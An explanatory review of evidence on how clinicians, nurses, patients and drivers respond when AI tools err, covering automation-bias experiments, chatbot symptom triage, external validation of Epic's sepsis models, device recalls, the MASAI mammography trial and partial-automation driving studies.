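Researchers give doctors, nurses and members of the public cases with known answers and record what they do when the AI is wrong. This is hard to study in ordinary practice because clinicians often don't learn that an AI's answer was wrong.

### Physicians trained to question AI

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) alongside their usual references, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations as the model had written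 them. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in graded both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

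The average understates the loss on the altered cases. If scores on the other three cases did not change, scores on the altered ones fell by about 28 points. If the physicians who ignored ChatGPT also lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on those cases (28 ÷ 0.7). Twenty hours of training did not prevent the decline, although the physicians might have done even worse without it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison.

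It also had no group that worked without AI, which makes the 14 points harder to interpret. Some of the gap probably comes from good advice helping physicians who would have missed the diagnosis on their own, rather than from bad advice misleading physicians who would have got it right. But wrong advice can also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below what they achieved unaided.

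Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial with a different objection. Doctors may do worse with wrong information wherever it comes from, so the result may have little to do with AI. A third group that got the same three errors, in the same words, from a colleague or a reference book would settle this. If they lost as many points, the AI label would not be the cause.

In a similar earlier experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate whether it was labelled as human or AI. The experiment did not test whether a chatbot's own prose is more persuasive than a human expert's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical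 reasoning, calls that concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

If a colleague's mistaken note misleads doctors just as much, the difficulty of understanding the software doesn't explain their mistakes. Qazi and colleagues also chose the errors themselves, and six cases are far too few for anyone to learn a pattern. Their trial therefore measures whether doctors catch an error in front of them, not whether they know in advance where a tool is weak.

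### A model's own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by using a model's real errors. In their system, CORA, a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its sources.

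The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%). When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in only 64.3% of cases. They did not defer to CORA blindly, but they could not reliably tell when they should.

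Whether the doctors kept their own right answer seems to have depended a lot on how they judged CORA's citations. They kept it 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. So they were checking the sources, but the check failed when a source appeared to support the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the cause may partly run the other way, because a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously.

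Requiring every physician to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's probably helped as well. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Sepsis alerts and similar tools usually give a score without reasons, so staff have less to check. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe their study of an early warning tool for intensive care. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The tool had four configurations: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, highlighting of relevant data in the patient's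 vital signs, and both the prediction and the highlighting.

With the most accurate predictions, the participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages measure how well the ratings of concern matched the patients' true condition, not how many patients would have come to harm. If every prediction on a ward were one of these two extremes, and each had the effect in the middle of its range (a 60% gain or a 108% loss), average performance would be the same as without AI when about 36% of the predictions were misleading (60 ÷ 168). A tool that misled less often than that would raise average performance but still lead to some very bad decisions.

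The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. When participants were shown a misleading prediction on these cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse. Adding the highlights to the prediction made no significant difference. Morey and colleagues' later analysis suggests that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong, which they do not attribute to a lack of effort.

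This study is better evidence than the Qazi trial for the claim about complexity, because the participants could do the task, had the patient's data in front of them, and still could not tell where the tool was failing. It is not conclusive, because no group was shown a wrong percentage from a simple formula printed on a card, which might have swayed them just as much.

### Novices and experts

If users make mistakes because they lack medical knowledge, experts should be much harder to mislead. The best-known test is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions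 were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were good. Their accuracy differed more when the suggestions were bad, and the most experienced readers still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Because the comparison is again between good and bad advice, part of each group's drop in accuracy may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

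The ten correct answers at the start also misled the readers about the system's accuracy. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was over the last 40 images, would get the first ten right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Readers who inferred from the first ten that the system was very good were reasoning sensibly from an unrepresentative sample. Users of a real product could be misled in the same way by luck, or because a vendor chose the demonstration cases.

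A smaller study suggests the opposite about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of arteries, on brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false alarms. On scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

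Chance could explain part of the disagreement with Dratsch and colleagues. With 30 readings in each condition, the finding of "no change" has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points even if the readings are independent, so the very experienced readers may have been somewhat swayed. The tasks also differ. An expert can look at the spot marked as an aneurysm and dismiss a false mark, but a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole image, with nothing as definite to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify, which fits this explanation.

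Other studies mostly suggest that skill at the particular task helps. Gaube and colleagues found that doctors in internal and emergency medicine over-relied on bad advice more than radiologists, who read more chest X-rays. Morey and colleagues disagree, writing that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Their study included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about experts. The two positions may still be compatible, because skill at reading a given kind of image is different from seniority or general knowledge of AI. The physicians whom Qazi and colleagues tested had plenty of general knowledge of AI.

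Warning clinicians that a system is unreliable may not be enough either, because a general warning does not identify which answers are wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Doctors can reasonably change their minds after seeing AI output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that they had overlooked a finding and that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly cited trust in the AI. An overlooked finding is a good reason to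 revise a reading, because the resident can see it. Becoming more confident because of an unexplained score is harder to justify, unless the resident knows how accurate the tool is on similar images.

### From test cases to the clinic

All of these experiments used prepared cases, in which someone had already decided which facts to include. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and is accountable for mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence on language models for diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks, not from consultations that unfold as the doctor asks questions.

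Doctors also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' readings in a study with the original screening decisions. The study set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and radiologists who read it without AI caught markedly more cancers and raised markedly more false alarms than the original readers had. With AI, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%. Radiologists see more cancer when they expect to find it, so the effect of AI in a screening clinic may differ in size from the effect measured on such a set.

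Planted errors add to the uncertainty. Half of the recommendations in the Qazi trial's altered group were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a tool with such high error rates, so the experiments exaggerate how often doctors meet a wrong answer. They may not exaggerate the danger, though, because people who often see a tool fail have more chance to become wary of it. With a tool that fails once in 200 cases, a doctor might accept each error even more readily.

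*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics of PreA, a chatbot that supported specialist consultations. The trial found no sign that doctors copied PreA's assessments wholesale. If they had, their clinical notes should have looked different from those of doctors without it. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. This is reassuring about routine work but less informative about errors, because the notes would also look the same if PreA's assessments usually matched the doctors' own, and a handful of patients harmed by wrong advice would barely affect the comparison.

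### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much a chatbot helps people who have to assess symptoms on their own. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine they were the patient, choose what to do, and name the conditions they had considered.

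The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

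Participants who used AI did no better or worse than the control group at choosing a course of action, but they did significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included a relevant condition.

The transcripts show two separate problems, the first of which was in what people told the model. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of the conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% of those with Llama 3 and 73.2% of those with Command R+, an average of about 69%. So roughly 26 of the original 95 percentage points were lost because no relevant condition came up in the conversation. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. The person supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those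 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The second and larger breakdown was in what people took from the models' answers. Accuracy fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the person's final response. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. In people's final lists, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so people were choosing among the suggestions little better than at random. One person explained a decision by saying that the AI had seemed quite confident.

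The scoring may account for some of this second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours answers that name many conditions, and people named only 1.33 on average. Someone who chose the wrong one of two suggestions scored nothing, even if the conversation had made them better informed.

Two conversations about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, show how hard it can be for a patient to know which details an AI needs. Both people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of inconsistent answers to very similar messages. But only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, which a doctor would consider very important. A lay person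 has no way of knowing how much that detail matters. The stiff neck alone should arguably have been enough for GPT-4o to recommend emergency care, so the model was at fault too.

People struggled partly because they lacked medical knowledge, not only because language models are complex. A patient who calls a doctor may leave out the same symptom, but the doctor will ask about it. The models' sensitivity to small changes in wording is closer to the irregular error boundary that the theory describes, because a person who gets good advice one day cannot assume that a slightly different message will get good advice the next.

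### Why benchmarks missed the problem

Companies usually test medical models on exam questions. Bean and colleagues chose 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while people using it on the matching scenario scored below 20%. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of people using the models.

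Exam questions don't test for either of these failures. The question includes the relevant findings, so no user can leave out a detail such as where the pain was. The score depends on the model's own answer, so no user has to decide which suggestion to believe. A high score shows that the model has the medical knowledge, which the researchers had already confirmed by giving it the scenarios directly.

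The researchers also replaced the people with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did much better than real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. A model told to act as a patient without medical knowledge still describes its symptoms in an orderly way. The simulated patients' results on each scenario were unrelated to how well real people named conditions on it. They were also far too uniform, choosing the right action either every time or never for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

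Researchers can make simulated patients less cooperative, for example by giving them cognitive biases. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, ordinary simulated dialogue changed the accuracy of six models by at most six percentage points compared with a plain exam question, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patients had cognitive biases. Adding these biases makes the test harder and perhaps more realistic, though only a comparison with real patients could confirm the realism.

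### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Current models have more medical knowledge and are better at asking questions, so the gap may have narrowed. The closest to a repeat is a completed randomized trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, participants read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and the urgency, then revised their answers using either the Chinese language model DeepSeek or a search engine. Recording answers before and after improves on the British design because it shows how each person's answers changed after using the tool. The researchers do not appear to have published results yet.

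Better interviewing seems to reduce the first breakdown. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026) reports a Google study in which 13,917 people described their real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. Four versions asked follow-up questions, while the fifth let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. All four were significantly more likely than the fifth to list the diagnosis that the user later reported getting from a healthcare provider. The study measured whether the chatbot's list was right, but not whether people understood it or acted on it, so it did not test the second breakdown. The chatbot also ran on Gemini Flash 2.0, which is no longer new.

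Newer models still make errors, even when tested without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Across 960 responses to written cases, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised getting checked within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, if the description included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* later compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated the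 urgency.

A cautious patient who tested ChatGPT Health by describing a stroke would probably get the right advice and might wrongly conclude that it recognises other emergencies too.

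## Records of systems in everyday use

Hospital records and cameras in cars cover months of use, whereas an experiment with prepared cases lasts an hour or two and the researchers choose the errors. Over those months, hospitals use the software on patients unlike those in its training data, and drivers settle into habits. These data can therefore show how a system's accuracy differs between hospitals and how people use it once the novelty has worn off. They seldom show what users believed, because the data look the same whether a nurse ignores an alert because she distrusts the software, has already examined the patient or is too busy to look.

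### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case is a sepsis alert from Epic Systems. At the time, more than half of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's electronic health records. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model behind the alert from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it. The model recalculated each patient's risk several times an hour as a score from 0 to 100, and Epic advised hospitals to set the alert threshold between 5 and 8. Epic reported in its documents an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

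*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first independent check of the model. External validation means testing a model on people or places other than those it was developed on. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had set the alert threshold at 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

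Most of the 843 correct alerts probably made little difference, because 660 of those patients received antibiotics in good time anyway. The other 183 received them late. So did about 40% of the 1,709 patients the model missed, or roughly 680. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 860 late-treated patients, or 21%, which is poor for a tool meant to find these people. Accounts of the study, including Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, often give this share as 7%, but 183 is 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

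Epic objected that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag many patients, and had not allowed for the tuning that should come before use. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

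Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a model can score well by detecting signs that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

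Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on this. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and cut off the model's scores at three different points.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
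| Before clinicians ordered any treatment or test for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did slightly worse than guessing on predictions made before clinicians had acted. Part of this drop in performance may be because the earlier cut-off gave the model less data. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so for most patients an alert was useful only if it came very early.

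### What the clinicians could have known

The model's complexity explains very little of this. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest machine-learning methods, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could look up its accuracy on a company website. A specialist who read the list of inputs would have seen antibiotics, and might have suspected that the model's predictions partly reflected doctors' existing suspicions.

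A nurse had little reason to read the model's formula, and if she had looked up its accuracy, she would have found figures well above what it achieved on her patients. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Clinicians had no test of the model on their own patients, although the hospital already had the records to run one. This fits London's argument that users need to know how reliable a tool is more than how it works, although in this case looking at the inputs would have given good reason to run the test sooner.

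It is also unclear how many clinicians trusted the alert. Of the patients it missed, 60% still got antibiotics in time, so their doctors and nurses were evidently not waiting for it. The records can't show whether any of the other 40% got antibiotics late because a clinician took the absence of an alert as a good sign.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. This method is much harder to follow than a weighted sum. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Hospitals can now train the model on their own records.

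The more complex model predicts sepsis better than the old version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had first trained it on local records. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it stayed at 0.80 or above when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. The table shows the score at which the new model catches 60% of sepsis cases at each health system.

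| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients flagged at that score who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 30 is far above the alert threshold in Michigan but below it at Emory. A doctor who moved from one to the other would see the same software and the same 0-to-100 scale, but what she had learned about the scores would be wrong. False alarms also remain common. To catch one case that will develop within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site.

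The new version of Epic's sepsis model cannot make accurate predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who already had sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% in Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the model's sensitivity in Michigan from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.70). Any nurse could remember this limit, but how much it matters depends on how fast the hospital's laboratory works.

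The results may also slightly overstate the system's performance, because doctors were receiving its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly by those orders. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small.

Many hospitals have not switched to the second version. Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using it as of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

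### Accuracy in different places and over time

Michigan's result was typical. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the outside tests of Epic's models and put the first sepsis model's AUC at 0.65. In one study they included, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The AUC was lowest at the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest at two hospitals where fewer than 5% did. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is hard to tell apart from a very sick person's other problems.

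Makers don't always overstate their systems' performance. Epic's index for predicting that a patient will deteriorate had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites, though individual tests ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Its end-of-life model scored 0.76, well below the advertised 0.89. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The sepsis results did come from those models.

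A sepsis model for children, which Nationwide Children's Hospital developed and Epic distributes, has also performed poorly at other hospitals. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits at eight sites in New York. The model identified 36% of the 189 children with sepsis, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. It did worse for children under five, for Black children and in smaller community hospitals. Of the children without an alert, 99% did not have sepsis, which the article presents as somewhat reassuring, but a program that never raised an alert would have done just as well on that measure because only about one visit in 880 involved sepsis. Epic responded that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis from the model's, and that each hospital validates and adjusts the model for its own patients.

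Even when a model is tested in the hospital where it will be used, the result can mislead staff on a particular ward. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version in nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 by the one American hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 by a third used for public health statistics. More than two-thirds of these visits were to the emergency department and ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and most were easy to tell from the sick. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 figure was only 0.75, so a ward doctor who had read the 0.89 figure would expect too much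 of the model.

Dutta and colleagues also checked for drift, a change in accuracy over time, by recalculating the AUC every week from March to August 2024, and found none. Less than six months is a short time to look for drift, so differences between places are much better documented here than decline over time.

Complex models may even transfer better between settings than simple ones. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared departments within a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical measurements differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis, compared with only 38% in intensive care. Simple scores with fixed rules became less accurate where their measurements stopped being informative, while the accuracy of machine learning models varied less. If the result holds elsewhere,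 doctors may find a simple score's errors easier to predict but will also encounter more of them.

### Recalls

Recalls are another record of failure in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. MedTech Dive reported that the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by delayed or lost function, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

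The early timing of the recalls suggests that ordinary use exposes faults that testing before sale missed, though makers and customers may also watch new products more closely. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Nearly all AI devices have never been through a clinical trial, so it is little evidence of a link between missing trials and recalls that, as study leader Tinglong Dai said, the vast majority of recalled devices hadn't either.

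Ren and colleagues reviewed 903 devices and found that "use" was the most common problem among recalled products. They estimated that devices with a use-related problem had 3.3 times the recall rate of others, but this estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of 0.97 to 10.7.

A recall also depends on somebody noticing the fault. When a scanner shuts down, users complain the same day, but a model can miss two-thirds of sepsis cases without any visible sign of failure. Researchers in Michigan discovered one such failure only by reviewing 38,455 hospital stays. The low number of recalls is therefore weak evidence that diagnostic AI rarely makes mistakes.

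### Mammography under fixed rules

A Swedish trial of breast screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), had a much better outcome. The trial was randomized, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than hospital records, and it took place within the country's routine screening programme, with ordinary patients and radiologists. It assigned 105,934 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with a commercial AI system called Transpara.

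AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored each mammogram in its group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The ASCO Post reports that, in the earlier results, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and they detected 29% more cancers with no increase in false positives.

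Extra detections do not prove a benefit, because screening also finds tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Interval cancers are a more telling measure. These are cancers found between screenings, or within two years of the last one, after the screening itself found nothing. In January, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. Headlines that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstate this result, because with so few cases the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than two radiologists, and they did, with much less work for the radiologists. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*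 (Hall, 2026) adds that invasive interval cancers were 16% less common in the AI group.

None of this required the radiologists to understand the model or know which cancers it tends to miss. The programme's designers had settled in advance what each score would lead to, so nobody had to decide how far to trust the AI when assigning readers to each mammogram. The rules also limited the harm the AI could do, because at least one radiologist read every image. That radiologist still had to judge the AI's marks and could have been swayed by a wrong one, as radiologists were in the experiment with invented BI-RADS suggestions. But the programme's overall results were at least as good as before. The trial tested one product in one country, and a hospital using the same software without the rules could not count on the same results.

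A second, less certain example comes from hospital wards. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey connected Epic's deterioration index to automatic alerts for their emergency teams, and that mortality fell by 18%. The index is only moderately accurate, so much of the benefit may have come from getting a team to the bedside sooner. That would support the same point, since a hospital can benefit from an imperfect score if it has decided who responds and how.

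### A month behind the wheel

Drivers using partial automation have no such protocol and have to decide from minute to minute how closely to watch. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two studies that recorded what drivers did over a month.

In one study, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent 29 volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. The drivers were much more likely to check a phone or eat while using the system than when driving unaided. According to CarExpert, one group had the standard software, another had better lane-centring and the third had improved attention reminders. The first two groups were distracted more often in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group's level of distraction hardly changed, but only because it was already high at the start,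 at more than 30% of the time the system was on. The researchers could not say whether the software caused these differences, and with about ten people in each group, a few unusual drivers could have caused them.

In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The Reuters journalist Roy reported that they drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which in most cases prevented a stronger warning. Many soon learned how long they could go before the next warning.

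These drivers were good learners. They received a warning about every three miles, or about 275 per driver, and a nudge always had the same immediate effect. Dangerous errors are far rarer, so in a month the drivers could learn thoroughly how the reminder worked but almost nothing about when the car might hit something.

The recordings don't show whether the drivers overestimated the car or knowingly took a risk, so we can't tell from them whether complexity contributed to the distraction. Distraction increased over the month in two of the Volvo groups, which is consistent with either explanation, since every uneventful trip makes the car seem more capable and the risk seem smaller.

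### Insurance claims

If partial automation prevented many crashes, or if distraction caused many, insurers should see it in their claims. A 2019 bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, based on fewer than 9,000 insured vehicle-years. According to Insurance-Canada.ca (2020), collision claims were 1% lower and claims for damage to other people's property were 12% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

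Larger studies found no added benefit from partial automation. Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes* reports that property damage claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 were 8% lower with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings than without them. Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. IIHS gives similar results for BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Their property damage claims were 13% lower with automatic braking and warnings, and 25% lower if the car also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation brought no significant further reduction.

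HLDI's files come from insurers that cover 85% of private cars in the United States, but the files don't show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on. These gaps can easily hide the automation's effect on crashes. Suppose drivers use the system for a tenth of their mileage and it prevents a fifth of the crashes that would have happened during those miles. If crashes are equally common on all roads, total claims fall by only 2%.

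Automotive Dive explains that Jessica Cicchino of IIHS added police reports to the analysis because they record which road a crash happened on. If lane-centring prevents crashes, the benefit should appear on motorways, where people mostly use it. Edmunds reports that Rogues with automatic braking and warnings had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues without them, and 54% fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control. Cars with partial automation had even lower crash rates, but IIHS did not credit the automation. Cars with the most expensive packages can differ in other equipment and in who buys them. David Harkey, the institute's president, called partial automation a convenience, not a safety technology, and compared it to power windows and heated seats in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise (2024).

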